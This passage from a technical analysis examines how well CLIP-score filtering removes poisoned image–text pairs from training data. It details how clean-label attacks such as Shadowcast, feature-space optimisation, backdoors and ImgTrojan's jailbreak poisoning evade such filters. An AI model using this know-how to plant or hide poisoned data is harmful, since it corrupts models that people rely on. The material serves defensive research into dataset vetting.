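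Maini and colleagues' sample of 500 pairs gives a rough idea of how common these errors are, which four hand-picked examples can't. Their filter masks any text in the image before computing the CLIP score, then removes the lower-scoring half. That half included 76 of the 234 pairs where the picture matched the caption and the image had no text. Because these pairs had no text to mask, their scores were in effect ordinary CLIP scores. All of them had already passed LAION's threshold, so tightening it enough to halve the dataset would remove roughly a third of the cleanest pairs.

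*Devil in the Number* (2023) found that digits and bracketed text noticeably distort the score, so some high-quality pairs score low. In one of its examples, a wrong text scored higher than the correct one.

Yu and colleagues suspected that CLIP filtering also removes useful pictures of digits. They searched DataComp's pool for such images and put 1.6 million back, which raised digit recognition accuracy from 12.2% to 30.4%. This result fits their suspicion, but adding pictures of digits would probably have helped even if the filter hadn't removed useful ones.

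The score can also reject suitable pairs when the caption gives background information. A sentence such as "Bangui makes textiles, food products, beer, shoes, and soap" can accompany a suitable picture of the city without describing anything in it. These wrong rejections differ between languages and groups of people, which matters when choosing a threshold.

### How closely the score follows human judgement

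How well CLIPScore agrees with people depends heavily on the kind of text. *VCRScore* (2025) compared CLIPScore with human ratings of captions using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.506 on 360 image–caption pairs from the paper's own test set and 0.652 on 17,794 pairs from other sources. These captions were written to describe pictures, the kind of text on which CLIP does best.

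*Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) used encyclopedia-style sentences, including the one about Bangui, with generated images. The score's Pearson correlation with expert ratings of how well text and image matched was only 0.17. This isn't strictly comparable with the other figures, which aren't Pearson correlations, but the gap is large.

A correlation measures how well the score ranks pairs, not the share of pairs that a filter judges correctly. That share depends on what counts as a match. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023), which assembled 31,855 labelled pairs for testing image–text consistency checks, counts a pair as a match only if the image accurately shows every detail in the text. Under that definition, one wrong colour makes a pair a mismatch, even if its score is high.

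Hand checks of LAION pairs disagree for the same reason. LAION's team counted only 0.09% of its captions as bad. In Maini and colleagues' sample, 3.7% of pairs are bad if only unconnected pairs count, and 24.4% if text-only pairs count too. But they attribute most of the unconnected pairs to missing image links, so the original images may have matched their captions when LAION scored them.

### A false detail can raise the score

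For vetting, the most worrying error is a false statement about an object that the caption names correctly. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this directly in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They added one plausible but false detail to a short, correct description of a photograph. For example, "a dog" might become "a dog on a skateboard" when the picture has no skateboard. They checked the final examples against the images by hand.

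A longer text with a false detail should score lower than a short, true one. On 509 comparisons using COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, CLIP scored the short text higher only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 40.2% when the false detail was an object or its description, and 27.8% when it was a relation between objects. On 474 comparisons using web images from CC3M, the rate was similar, at 36.1%.

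Some of this may be due to style, since a bare phrase like "a dog" looks less like a typical caption than a longer phrase does, and extra words may raise the CLIP score in general. A filter that uses only the final score can't correct for this. In about two thirds of these comparisons, any threshold that accepted the true text would also have accepted the false one.

A clear, unaltered photograph of a particular car, paired with the false claim that its brakes often fail, could easily score as well as an honest pair. The caption names the car correctly, and nothing in the picture contradicts the claim. A higher threshold wouldn't reliably fix this, because whenever the false caption scores higher than the true one, a stricter filter drops the true one first.

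## When does an image optimized in feature space pass the check?

An attacker who knows that a dataset builder filters by CLIP score can design images to pass the filter. One way is feature-space optimization, which changes an image's pixels slightly so that an encoder gives it an embedding close to that of something else the attacker has chosen. A person still recognizes the original picture.

An attacker who wants a model to call cats aeroplanes could caption a cat photograph "an aeroplane on a runway" and alter the photograph until its embedding matches the caption's. The pair will then pass a check that uses the same encoder. But the pair may also be harmless, because a model that takes its image features from that encoder gets essentially the same features as it would from an ordinary aeroplane photograph.

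Alternatively, the attacker could caption an aeroplane photograph correctly and alter the image until its embedding resembles that of a cat photograph. The Shadowcast attack works this way and can change a model's responses about cats. A check with the same encoder should give the pair a low score, because it compares a cat-like image embedding with text about an aeroplane. In tests, most such pairs pass anyway, and the reasons are only partly known.

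### A cat photograph altered to fit an aeroplane caption

Suppose a genuine aeroplane photograph scores 0.31 with the caption. The attacker alters the cat photograph until its embedding is within 0.02 of the genuine photograph's embedding, with both scaled to length 1. The altered cat photograph must score at least 0.29, so it passes a threshold of 0.28.

To prove this, let u be the embedding of the genuine photograph, v the embedding of the altered one and t the embedding of the caption, all of length 1. The two CLIP scores are u·t and v·t, and

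|v·t − u·t| = |(v − u)·t| ≤ ‖v − u‖ ‖t‖ = ‖v − u‖

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product to the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score therefore changes by at most the distance between the image embeddings, whatever the pictures show. An altered image is certain to pass if this distance is smaller than 0.03, the genuine photograph's margin above the threshold in this example. A stricter threshold shrinks the margin, but the attacker can then imitate a photograph with a higher score.

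*Robust CLIP* (2024), which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to resist altered images, proves a more general bound for embeddings of any length. The change in cosine similarity is at most twice the distance between the embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. The theorem compares two encoders' embeddings of one image, but the same algebra covers one encoder's embeddings of two images. For embeddings of length 1, the bound allows a drop of 0.04 in the example, to 0.27, which would not guarantee a pass. The direct proof gives a tighter bound because it measures the distance after scaling.

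For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a distance of 0.02 requires the two image embeddings to have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance is 0.14, and the guaranteed minimum score falls to 0.17.

An image at that distance could still pass easily, because the bound describes the worst case, in which nearly the whole difference points away from the caption. In 512 dimensions, a difference in a random direction would typically change the score by about 0.14/√512, or 0.006. The difference left after optimization isn't random, so neither the bound nor this estimate predicts the actual score.

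### Scores above any genuine pair

The attacker can optimize an image directly toward the caption's embedding, without a genuine photograph to imitate, and the score can then rise far above that of a real pair. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) took 100 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random label and altered it to match that label. They used ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extend CLIP to sound and, in ImageBind's case, to thermal images.

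| Average similarity | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its own label | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Photograph and a random label | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| The same, after the smallest change tested | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| The same, after a change of the size usual in such research | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Even the smallest change produced about twice the similarity of a genuine pair. The tests used finished models and involved no training on the altered images, but they measured the same similarity that a filter computes. A threshold high enough to drop the images that average 0.96 on ImageBind would also drop every ordinary pair.

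An attacker who stops optimizing earlier can evade a filter that flags unusually high scores. In another test, Zhang and colleagues could only submit images and read the resulting embeddings. They stopped altering each image once the encoder matched it to the wrong label. This succeeded for 98% of the images on ImageBind and all of them on AudioCLIP, with average similarities of 0.26 and 0.16. Genuine pairs score about the same, so an upper limit wouldn't have caught these images.

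A single image can also match many captions. Freiberger and colleagues optimized three images to match the titles of ten artworks all at once. The artworks themselves score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

| Optimized image | Scores with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Unrecognizable to a person | 0.54–0.55 |
| Recognizable as a picture, with visible artefacts | 0.45–0.49 |
| Made without access to the model's weights | 0.32–0.38 |

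Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, raised the average over these titles to about 0.66, with a peak of 0.709 for the Mona Lisa, while keeping the starting picture fairly clear. (They also propose a detector for such images.)

The effect extends beyond the chosen captions. Freiberger and colleagues optimized images for 25 ImageNet labels. These images outscored at least 97.9% of the real photographs with those labels, and 74% to 89% of the photographs in the 975 classes whose labels they hadn't used. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer image–text models, were also vulnerable.

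Freiberger and colleagues link this weakness to the modality gap. Embeddings of real photographs stay on the image side of the gap, but altered pixels can produce an embedding nearer to the text. The recognizable image's embedding has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with that of the photograph it started from. Liang and colleagues measured an average of 0.47 between pairs of photographs, though possibly on a different version of CLIP.

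To test whether the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings helps the attack, the team shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other. The existing images, optimized for 25 labels, then outscored only 1.3% to 3.2% of real photographs. But new images optimized against the shifted model still outscored 39% to 63% of them, so narrowing the gap weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

Zhang and colleagues' result is more relevant to poisoning because a poisoned pair has only one caption. Matching many captions also requires a more visible change to the image, and Freiberger and colleagues got poor results when they kept the image closer to the original.

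### A change made for one encoder may fail on another

All of this assumes that the attacker optimized the image against the checking encoder. If the filter uses another encoder, the result depends on transfer, which is how much a change optimized against one encoder also affects another. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer for two encoder designs, the vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet. OpenCLIP is an openly developed version of CLIP. Each figure is the share of images that the tested encoder matched to the attacker's label.

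| Encoder used for the optimization | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Optimized images nearly always transferred between encoders of the same design, but almost never between encoders of different designs. The high transfer rates come from closely related encoders, since ImageBind builds on a ViT version of CLIP and AudioCLIP on a ResNet version. The AudioCLIP figures are for a partly trained version that stayed close to CLIP, and the images failed on the finished version. Transfer between two separately trained transformer encoders, such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, could fall anywhere between these extremes.

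A second check with an encoder of another design would catch images optimized for only one encoder, but an attacker who expects two checks can prepare for both. When Zhang and colleagues optimized each image against both OpenCLIP models, the images usually worked on ImageBind and AudioCLIP too, although neither was used in the optimization.

Keeping the encoder secret helps only partly. Amazon's Titan is a commercial encoder whose design is not public. In a test of 50 images, 3% of those made with other encoders fooled Titan directly. Repeated queries to Titan raised the success rate to 30%, or to 42% when the search started from the images made with other encoders. The queries cost just over a dollar per image. LAION and DataComp both named the encoders they used for checking, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to guess.

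The alteration also has to survive any processing before the filter computes the score. JPEG compression cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When the optimization accounted for compression, the rates recovered to 88% and 94%. Recompression can therefore spoil an attack that didn't allow for it, but it isn't a dependable defence.

### An aeroplane photograph altered to resemble a cat

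*Shadowcast* moves the image in the other direction. Let A be the concept that the model should misread (cats in the example) and B the one that it should describe instead (aeroplanes). The attacker starts with a photograph of B and an accurate text that emphasizes B. The altered image x solves

minimize ‖F(x) − F(x_A)‖₂ subject to ‖x − x_B‖∞ ≤ ε

where F is a vision encoder, x_A is a photograph of A and x_B is the photograph of B. The first part brings the encoder's output for x close to its output for a photograph of A. The second limits how far any pixel value may move from the original, so x still looks like B to a person. The text fits what the person sees, which makes the pair a clean-label poison.

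Visual instruction tuning usually keeps the vision encoder frozen (unchanged) and trains the rest of the model to write text from the encoder's output. From the poisoned pairs, the model learns to write about aeroplanes when that output resembles a cat's. An ordinary cat photograph later produces a similar output, so the model describes an aeroplane even though the attack uses no trigger.

*Shadowcast* tests four tasks. In the first two, the attacker wants the model to give the wrong label, and in the last two, to make a misleading argument.

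| Photographs the model should misread (A) | What the poisoned pairs show and describe (B) |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| A car's check-engine light | A low-fuel light |
| Junk food, such as a hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health |

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions. With 50 poisoned pairs, about 1.4% of the data, the model called Trump "Biden" in over 95% of its answers about new photographs of Trump. It mistook the check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. With 30 poisoned pairs, both attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

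The results for the persuasion tasks are harder to interpret. A language model judged whether each answer supported the attacker's claim, and its judgments matched those of human judges 99% of the time. But LLaVA-1.5 already described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images before any poisoning, so a 60% success rate on that task would be only a small change. *Shadowcast* presents the LLaVA-1.5 results for these two tasks as curves and gives no exact rates for 50 pairs. On MiniGPT-v2, another vision-language model, 50 pairs produced success rates above 50% on all four tasks, but this is weak evidence for the video game task if MiniGPT-v2 had a similar starting rate.

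The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on two standard visual question-answering benchmarks, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the attack. The poison also survived JPEG compression on three of the four tasks.

The attack also transferred between models. Poisoned images made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 affected LLaVA-1.5, which has a different vision encoder, though less strongly than images made with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder. Success generally rose with the number of poisoned pairs, except on the junk-food task with images made with MiniGPT-v2.

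### The same pair under different encoders

For both kinds of altered image, the check's result can differ from a person's judgment and from one encoder to another. The table covers only the case where the change doesn't transfer to the second encoder.

| Altered image and its text | What a person sees | Embedding from the encoder used for the optimization | Embedding from a different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
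| Cat photograph with cat pixels altered to fit "an aeroplane on a runway" | Cat beside aeroplane text: mismatch | Aeroplane beside aeroplane text: high score | Cat beside aeroplane text: low score |
| Aeroplane photograph altered to resemble a cat, with aeroplane text | Aeroplane beside aeroplane text: match | Cat beside aeroplane text: low score expected | Aeroplane beside aeroplane text: high score |

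In both rows, checking with a different encoder gives the same result as checking by eye, so it detects the altered cat photograph but not the Shadowcast pair. If the perturbation partly transferred to the second encoder, the scores would fall somewhere in between.

The distance bound also applies to the Shadowcast pair, but here it hurts the attacker by capping the image's score. Suppose an ordinary cat photograph scores 0.16 with the aeroplane text. If the altered aeroplane image's embedding lies within 0.02 of the photograph's, the altered image scores at most 0.18, and a check with a threshold of 0.28 rejects the pair.

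This guarantee is as narrow as the earlier one. To reach a score of 0.28, the image's embedding would have to be at least 0.12 from the cat photograph's. At that distance, their cosine can still be 0.993, so an image could resemble the cat very closely and still pass. Shadowcast doesn't optimize for this, since its formula has no term for the text. A low score is therefore expected but not guaranteed.

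### Which of these pairs can do harm?

Suppose the filter and the trained model share one frozen encoder. The trainable part of the model then receives only the encoder's output, F(x). If F(x) is the same for the altered cat photograph and a genuine aeroplane photograph, training on either one with the aeroplane text changes the model in the same way. If the outputs are very close, the changes are nearly the same. The poisoned pair therefore acts as an ordinary aeroplane example and doesn't train the model to make false associations with cats.

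There is some evidence that later stages treat images optimized in feature space as examples of the attacker's label. Zhang and colleagues passed ImageBind embeddings of altered photographs to an image generator. A classifier assigned 64% of the generated pictures to the attacker's label and none to the original label. For unaltered photographs, only 42% of the generated pictures matched the correct label.

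But an image can score like a genuine pair while its embedding remains far from that of a genuine photograph. The query-based images that reached a similarity of 0.26 on ImageBind fooled its label matching but almost never led the generator to the attacker's label. When more queries raised the similarity to 0.37, the images did so 38% of the time. Training on such an image might teach the model something odd, but these experiments didn't test that.

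The argument also fails if the trained model has its own encoder, as a new CLIP model trained from scratch on LAION or DataComp pairs does. An altered cat photograph paired with text about an aeroplane could pass a filter that uses OpenAI's encoder, but the new model would still learn from the pixels of a cat beside that text, so for that model the pair is a dirty-label poison.

Any estimate of how much harm this would do is an inference, though a plausible one. The 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced were enough to redirect a CLIP model, but they never had to pass the filter. A new encoder might also link the caption to the altered pixel pattern instead of to the cat, which would weaken the attack.

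The Shadowcast pair raises the opposite problem for an attacker. With a shared frozen encoder, the poisoned image does harm because the encoder's output for it resembles the output for a cat, but that resemblance should also lower the image's score with text about an aeroplane. The closer the resemblance, the more strongly the image should teach the false association, and the less likely it is to pass the check.

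### Why harmful pairs pass anyway

Even so, Li and colleagues found that a CLIP-score filter misses nearly all pairs from Shadowcast and a related attack, MP-Nav. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may apply.

**A different checking encoder.** LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, but many filters use ViT-B/32. If a change optimized for the larger encoder hardly affects the smaller one, the filter compares what looks like an ordinary aeroplane image with an accurate caption and gives the pair a good score.

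*Nightshade* (2023) measured this effect in a similar attack, which poisons text-to-image models with pictures that look like one concept but have the features of another. An image–text similarity filter caught 47% of these poisons while removing 10% of the clean data. *Nightshade* reports that the changes strongly affected the image generator's features but had only a limited effect on the filter's encoder features.

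Weak transfer was measured as a cause in a related attack, but it is only an inference for Shadowcast pairs checked with ViT-B/32. *Nightshade* points out that generators learn to reconstruct images and may rely on fine detail, while models that match images with text focus more on high-level content. Two CLIP encoders are much more alike, so a change might transfer better between them. However, the filter caught the poisons far more often than clean pairs, which suggests that it could still detect some of the mismatch.

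If an attacker doesn't know the trained model's encoder, the poison must transfer to that encoder to do harm. But a change that transfers widely may also affect the checking encoder and lower the score. *Shadowcast* shows that harmful transfer is possible, but it doesn't test whether the same images pass a filter.

**Related concepts.** The concepts Shadowcast pairs are much more alike than a cat and an aeroplane. Trump and Biden both appear in suits at podiums, and both warning lights appear on dashboards. One of the healthy-food texts mentions a sandwich, a cup and a table, all of which could appear in a photograph of a burger meal.

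Suppose an unaltered photograph of junk food scores 0.31 with a text about a healthy meal. An altered image whose embedding is within 0.02 of the photograph's then scores at least 0.29 with that text and passes, even if the filter and the trained model share an encoder. Here the distance bound helps the attacker again, because the photograph already scored high with the false text.

The earlier tests with wrong nouns and false details in ordinary captions support this explanation, but it is still an inference that a photograph of junk food would score well with Shadowcast's healthy-food texts. The explanation fits some tasks better than others, since a text that names Joe Biden may score clearly lower with a photograph of Trump than with one of Biden.

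A poisoned pair can lose much of its score and still pass if the threshold is low. In DataComp's pool, a filter that removes only the lowest-scoring 10% of pairs on ViT-B/32 has a threshold of 0.193. A pair whose score falls from 0.31 to 0.22 when its image is altered would pass this filter but fail LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28.

The 0.193 cutoff was measured, but the score drop in the cat example is hypothetical. An image with that full drop would score 0.18 or lower and fail even the looser threshold. A low threshold therefore helps poisoned images most when weak transfer or related concepts have already limited the drop.

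**A pooled score and separate patch features.** CLIP computes the score from one pooled vector for the whole image, while the language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each patch. At 336 pixels, ViT-L/14 divides the image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so the language model receives 576 vectors.

An altered image could therefore resemble A in its patch features while its pooled vector stays close to B. The filter would give it a good score, and the model would still learn the false association. Even a filter with the same ViT-L/14 could miss it, because the filter would compare pooled vectors while the trained model uses patch features. The distance bound wouldn't help either, since it covers only the pooled vectors.

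This explanation is entirely an inference, because *Shadowcast* describes F as the vision encoder without specifying which of its outputs the formula compares. The pooled vector also depends on the patches, so a large change in either would probably affect the other somewhat.

A few extra scores could separate these explanations. If the poisoned pairs score well on ViT-B/32 but poorly on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, weak transfer is the likely cause. If they score well on both, the next step is to score an unaltered photograph of A against the same text. A high score would suggest that related concepts are the cause, while a low score would suggest that the pooled vector never moved close to A, even though the patch features the model uses did.

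## How many poisoned pairs do CLIP-score filters remove in tests?

CLIP-score filters remove nearly all poisoned pairs whose text is about a different subject from the picture. They miss most of those whose text largely fits the picture, a kind that many attacks on vision-language models use. An average over both kinds is misleading. Li and colleagues measured an average poison recall of 36.54% for a CLIP-score filter across 19 attacks, but the recall for every individual attack was at least 10 points away from that average.

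### One filter against 19 attacks

Li and colleagues used the filter as a baseline for their own method, TraceGuard. They rebuilt each attack from its original paper or code, at the original poisoning rate, and filtered the poisoned dataset. They then trained a model on the remaining data and compared the attack's success against it with the attack's success against a model trained without filtering. A negative number in the last column means the attack worked better after filtering.

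| Attack | Type of model attacked | Poison recall | Drop in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | Encoder | 100% | 100.0 |
| MM-Poison | Encoder | 99.7% | 18.7 |
| BadCLIP | Encoder | 97.7% | 69.5 |
| Patch Backdoor | Encoder | 97.4% | 37.5 |
| VL-Trojan | Vision-language | 96.6% | 96.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Encoder | 93.7% | 46.1 |
| BadCLIP++ | Encoder | 26.3% | 4.6 |
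| PoisonedEncoder | Encoder | 18.2% | 100.0 |
| BadSem | Vision-language | 13.2% | 8.4 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Encoder | 9.1% | 47.7 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | Vision-language | 7.9% | −1.3 |
| CBV | Vision-language | 7.6% | 0.0 |
| TrojVLM | Vision-language | 6.6% | 35.9 |
| BadMLLM | Vision-language | 6.5% | −0.7 |
| CorruptEncoder | Encoder | 6.5% | 0.0 |
| TokenSwap | Vision-language | 6.3% | 17.7 |
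| C² Attack | Encoder | 1.1% | 2.0 |
| Shadowcast | Vision-language | 0% | 0.2 |
| MP-Nav | Vision-language | 0% | 12.7 |

The filter removed more than 93% of the poisons in six attacks and an average of 8.4% in the other 13. It also removed 4.55% of the clean examples on average. Discarding 5% of a dataset at random would remove about 5% of the poisons, so on those 13 attacks the filter did little better than chance.

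### Which encoder and threshold did the baseline use?

Li and colleagues don't name the baseline's encoder or threshold. TraceGuard uses OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the baseline may use it too, but that is a guess.

The threshold is easier to work out, because the clean false-positive rate stays between 3.5% and 5.2% across all 19 attacks. This suggests that the filter dropped a fixed share of each dataset, about 5%. Three attacks have enough published figures to check this. On Text-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard removed every poison, 5.26% of the clean examples and 10% of the whole dataset. If p is the poisoned share,

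p + 0.0526 × (1 − p) = 0.10

which gives p = 5%. The CLIP-score filter removed 9.11% of those poisons and 4.82% of the clean examples, so it removed

0.05 × 9.11% + 0.95 × 4.82% = 5.0%

of the dataset. The same calculation gives 5.0% for BadCLIP++ and 5.1% for MP-Nav.

Li and colleagues cite LAION and DataComp as the source of their baseline, but a 5% cut is much looser than those projects' filters, which remove about 70% or more of DataComp's pool. The recall figures therefore apply to light filtering. A filter as strict as LAION's would remove more poisoned pairs, but also many more clean ones.

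### Text about the wrong subject

The filter has high recall on several attacks that pair an image with text about something else. Targeted Poisoning, for example, replaces an image's caption with text about an unrelated class. Patch Backdoor also adds a small patch to the image as a trigger, and the filter still removed 97.40% of its poisons. The patch doesn't make the image match the caption, so the score stays low.

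*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter against its own attack, MM-Poison. The researchers wanted an image search for sheep to return aeroplanes. They added 125 pairs of sheep captions and aeroplane photographs, 0.08% of the data, to a set of captioned photographs, then fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on that set.

They filtered with a different CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, and measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the CLIP score. Clean pairs clustered around a distance of 0.75 (a CLIP score of 0.25) and poisoned pairs around 0.85 (a score of 0.15). They set the threshold halfway between, at a score of 0.20.

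| Model | Sheep searches with an aeroplane in the top 10 | Average rank of the first aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 20.0% | 51.0 |
| Trained on poisoned data | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Trained on filtered data | 1.6% | 49.6 |

The filter stopped the attack, and ordinary image search worked about as well as before. Yang and colleagues don't report how many poisoned or clean pairs it removed, but their other results give a rough minimum for the poisons. A poisoning rate of 0.03% was enough to bring the first aeroplane up to about rank 6. Since the filtered model ranked aeroplanes about as low as the clean model did, the filter probably removed well over half the poisons. Li and colleagues later measured 99.68% recall on the same attack with a different dataset.

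The test conditions favoured the filter. People had written the captions to describe the photographs, so clean pairs scored more consistently than pairs with web alt-text would. Yang and colleagues also had a plot of the poisoned pairs' scores, which a real dataset builder wouldn't have. They recommend choosing the threshold by labelling a random sample by hand, but at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about one poisoned pair.

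*Nightshade* provides a third test of mismatched text, this time for image generators. Its image–text alignment filter caught 89% of dirty-label poisons at a 10% false-positive rate on LAION pairs. The paper also reports that 91% of the flagged pairs were poisoned (the filter's precision), but that figure depends on a test set with a large share of poisons. Among 500,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag 50,000 clean pairs and 267 poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.5%.

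### Text that mostly fits the picture

The same *Nightshade* filter caught only 47% of the paper's clean-label poisons, and Li and colleagues' baseline caught none of Shadowcast's.

To see how far such poisons differ from clean data, Li and colleagues compared the two sets of scores directly. They built weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks, keeping the share of poisoned examples fixed. For each full-strength attack, they measured

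shift = (median of poisons − median of clean examples) / IQR of clean examples

where a higher value means a more suspicious example. For CLIP scores, this means reversing the scale, because low scores are the suspicious ones. The IQR, or interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of the clean values. The team then set a cutoff that flags 5% of the clean examples and counted how many poisons it flags.

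| Attack | Shift in CLIP score | Poisons flagged at 5% false positives | Attack success without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | +0.55 | 2% | 97.2% |
| MP-Nav | −0.02 | 10% | 94.3% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | +0.13 | 12% | 79.9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | +0.04 | 13% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | +0.03 | 2% | 69.8% |

Shadowcast has the largest shift, but the filter flags almost none of its poisons. Suppose clean pairs have a median score of 0.30 and the middle half score between 0.27 and 0.33. A shift of 0.55 times the width of that range puts the median poison at 0.267. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, the lowest 5% fall below about 0.227, so a typical poison scores slightly lower than a typical clean pair and still passes easily.

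Even so, 2% is surprisingly low. If every poison's score had dropped by 0.55 interquartile ranges, about 18% would have fallen below the cutoff. Li and colleagues also report an average gap of only 0.21 interquartile ranges between the two distributions when scores are matched by rank, the lowest poison with the lowest clean pair and so on up the scale. The shift is therefore concentrated around the middle of the distribution, and the lowest scores, the only ones that affect what this filter removes, changed less.

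A stricter filter would do better against Shadowcast. A threshold that removes the lower-scoring half of the clean pairs would remove more than half of the poisons, because the median poison scores below the median clean pair. The same threshold would do no better than chance against MP-Nav, whose poisons have almost the same median score as clean pairs.

Some of the missed attacks use inaccurate text. BadSem creates a mismatch in meaning between image and text, and the filter caught 13.2% of its poisons. TokenSwap targets a model's understanding of how the parts of a scene fit together, and the filter caught 6.3% of its poisons. These results are consistent with CLIP's errors on ordinary captions, in that a poison can be plainly wrong and still pass as long as its text stays on the right subject.

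#### Instruction data

CLIP-score filtering removed less than 14% of the poisoned pairs in eight of the nine attacks on vision-language models, and an average of 6.0% across those eight. It removed 96.55% in the ninth, VL-Trojan, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that VL-Trojan's poisoned answers have nothing to do with the image, while the other attacks leave most of the answer intact.

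*ImgTrojan* (2024) tested a filter on a different kind of poisoned training pair, which teaches a vision-language model to treat an image as if it were a jailbreak prompt (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In the filter test, each pair's text contained both the jailbreak prompt and the image's original caption. When scored with ViT-B/32, 78.07% of the pairs passed a threshold of 0.3, so the filter would have removed about 22%.

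That pass rate is hard to reconcile with DataComp, where only the top fifth of web pairs reach 0.300 on the same encoder, and a jailbreak prompt should lower the score further. The original captions may have matched their images unusually well. Or the scores may use the rescaled CLIPScore metric, where 0.3 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.12 and even many unrelated pairs would pass. *ImgTrojan* takes its threshold from LAION-400M, which used the raw cosine, so the first explanation is more plausible. Either way, the result shows that a poisoned pair can still pass the test's threshold when the true caption is added to its text.

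#### A logo that the caption doesn't mention

An attack can also leave the text unchanged. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, blended a brand's logo into training images so that an image generator would add the logo to its pictures without being prompted to. On a collection of generated images and a set of tarot cards, the average image–text CLIP score changed by 0.008. Logos pasted in at random changed it by 0.015 and 0.010 respectively.

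A change of 0.008 affects the filter's decision only if the original image scored very close to the threshold. Jang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could bypass the filter by choosing images that already score high. They inferred this from the scores without running a filter, but the inference is strong because a caption such as "a backpack on a sunny hill" remains true after someone adds a logo to the backpack.

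This attack needs far more poisoned data than the others. For prompts that didn't mention the logo, the generator added it to 45% of its pictures when every training image contained it, and to 10.5% when a quarter of the training images did. The method therefore suits someone who publishes a whole dataset better than someone who can plant only a few hundred pairs in a web crawl.

### Conflicting results for BadCLIP

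In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the CLIP-score filter catches 97.73% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 3.60% of clean pairs. In their distribution test, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs catches only 2% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs. The two results can't both be right if the same pairs were scored with the same encoder, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

Researchers have published two attacks called BadCLIP, but both of Li and colleagues' tests cite the same one, so the shared name doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 2% figure is for the full-strength attack, not one of the weakened versions. That attack succeeded 69.8% of the time, about the same as the unfiltered attack in the main comparison.

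The training results support the higher figure. After CLIP-score filtering, BadCLIP's success rate fell by 69.54 points, to almost zero. In a separate control, removing about as many pairs at random left the rate at 57.5%. A filter that found only 2% of the poisoned pairs would be very unlikely to reduce the attack's success that much.

The most likely explanation is that the distribution test scored different pairs, or the same pairs in a different form. Li and colleagues say they chose attacks for this test in which each poisoned pair looks plausible, and they describe BadCLIP as "retaining natural captions". The scores would look clean if those captions described their own images, but would be low if the captions were taken from other images. It isn't clear from the paper which was the case, so BadCLIP is weak evidence for either kind of poison. The other four attacks don't have this problem,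 since each attack's two recall figures differ by at most 10 points.

### When high recall doesn't stop the attack

An attack can still succeed often when a filter misses only a few poisoned pairs. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a dirty-label attack that pairs each of 24 images with 35 texts about a different class. In Li and colleagues' test, the CLIP-score filter caught 93.67% of these pairs, but the attack's success rate fell by only 46 points, from about 93% to about 47%.

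With 35 poisoned texts per image, that recall would leave about two per image on average. But the filter could remove every poison for one image and leave several for another, and the attack on an image needs only enough of that image's poisons to remain.

VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies, had almost the same recall on ToxicTextCLIP (93.78%), but attack success didn't fall at all. The number of pairs removed therefore doesn't fully explain the results. The two filters may have missed different poisons, or attack success may vary a lot between training runs.

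In *Nightshade*, enough poisoned pairs survived the filter for the attack to keep working. The attack used 300 poisoned pairs per concept, so a filter with 47% recall left 159 of them. Removing the other 141 lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. In a separate experiment on the image generator SDXL, 300 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 97% and 100 still gave 85%, so removing about half was unlikely to make much difference.

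Against PoisonedEncoder, the filter removed only 18.20% of the poisons, but attack success fell from 100% to zero. This doesn't show that removing a fifth of the poisons is enough, because VDC removed 35.40% and had no effect on the attack. In Li and colleagues' tests of different versions of TraceGuard, the success rate of this attack was always either 0% or 100%, which suggests that there were very few test cases or that small changes can decide whether the attack works. The original attack used images without text, so Li and colleagues added a short prompt with the class name to each image to test it on image–text data.

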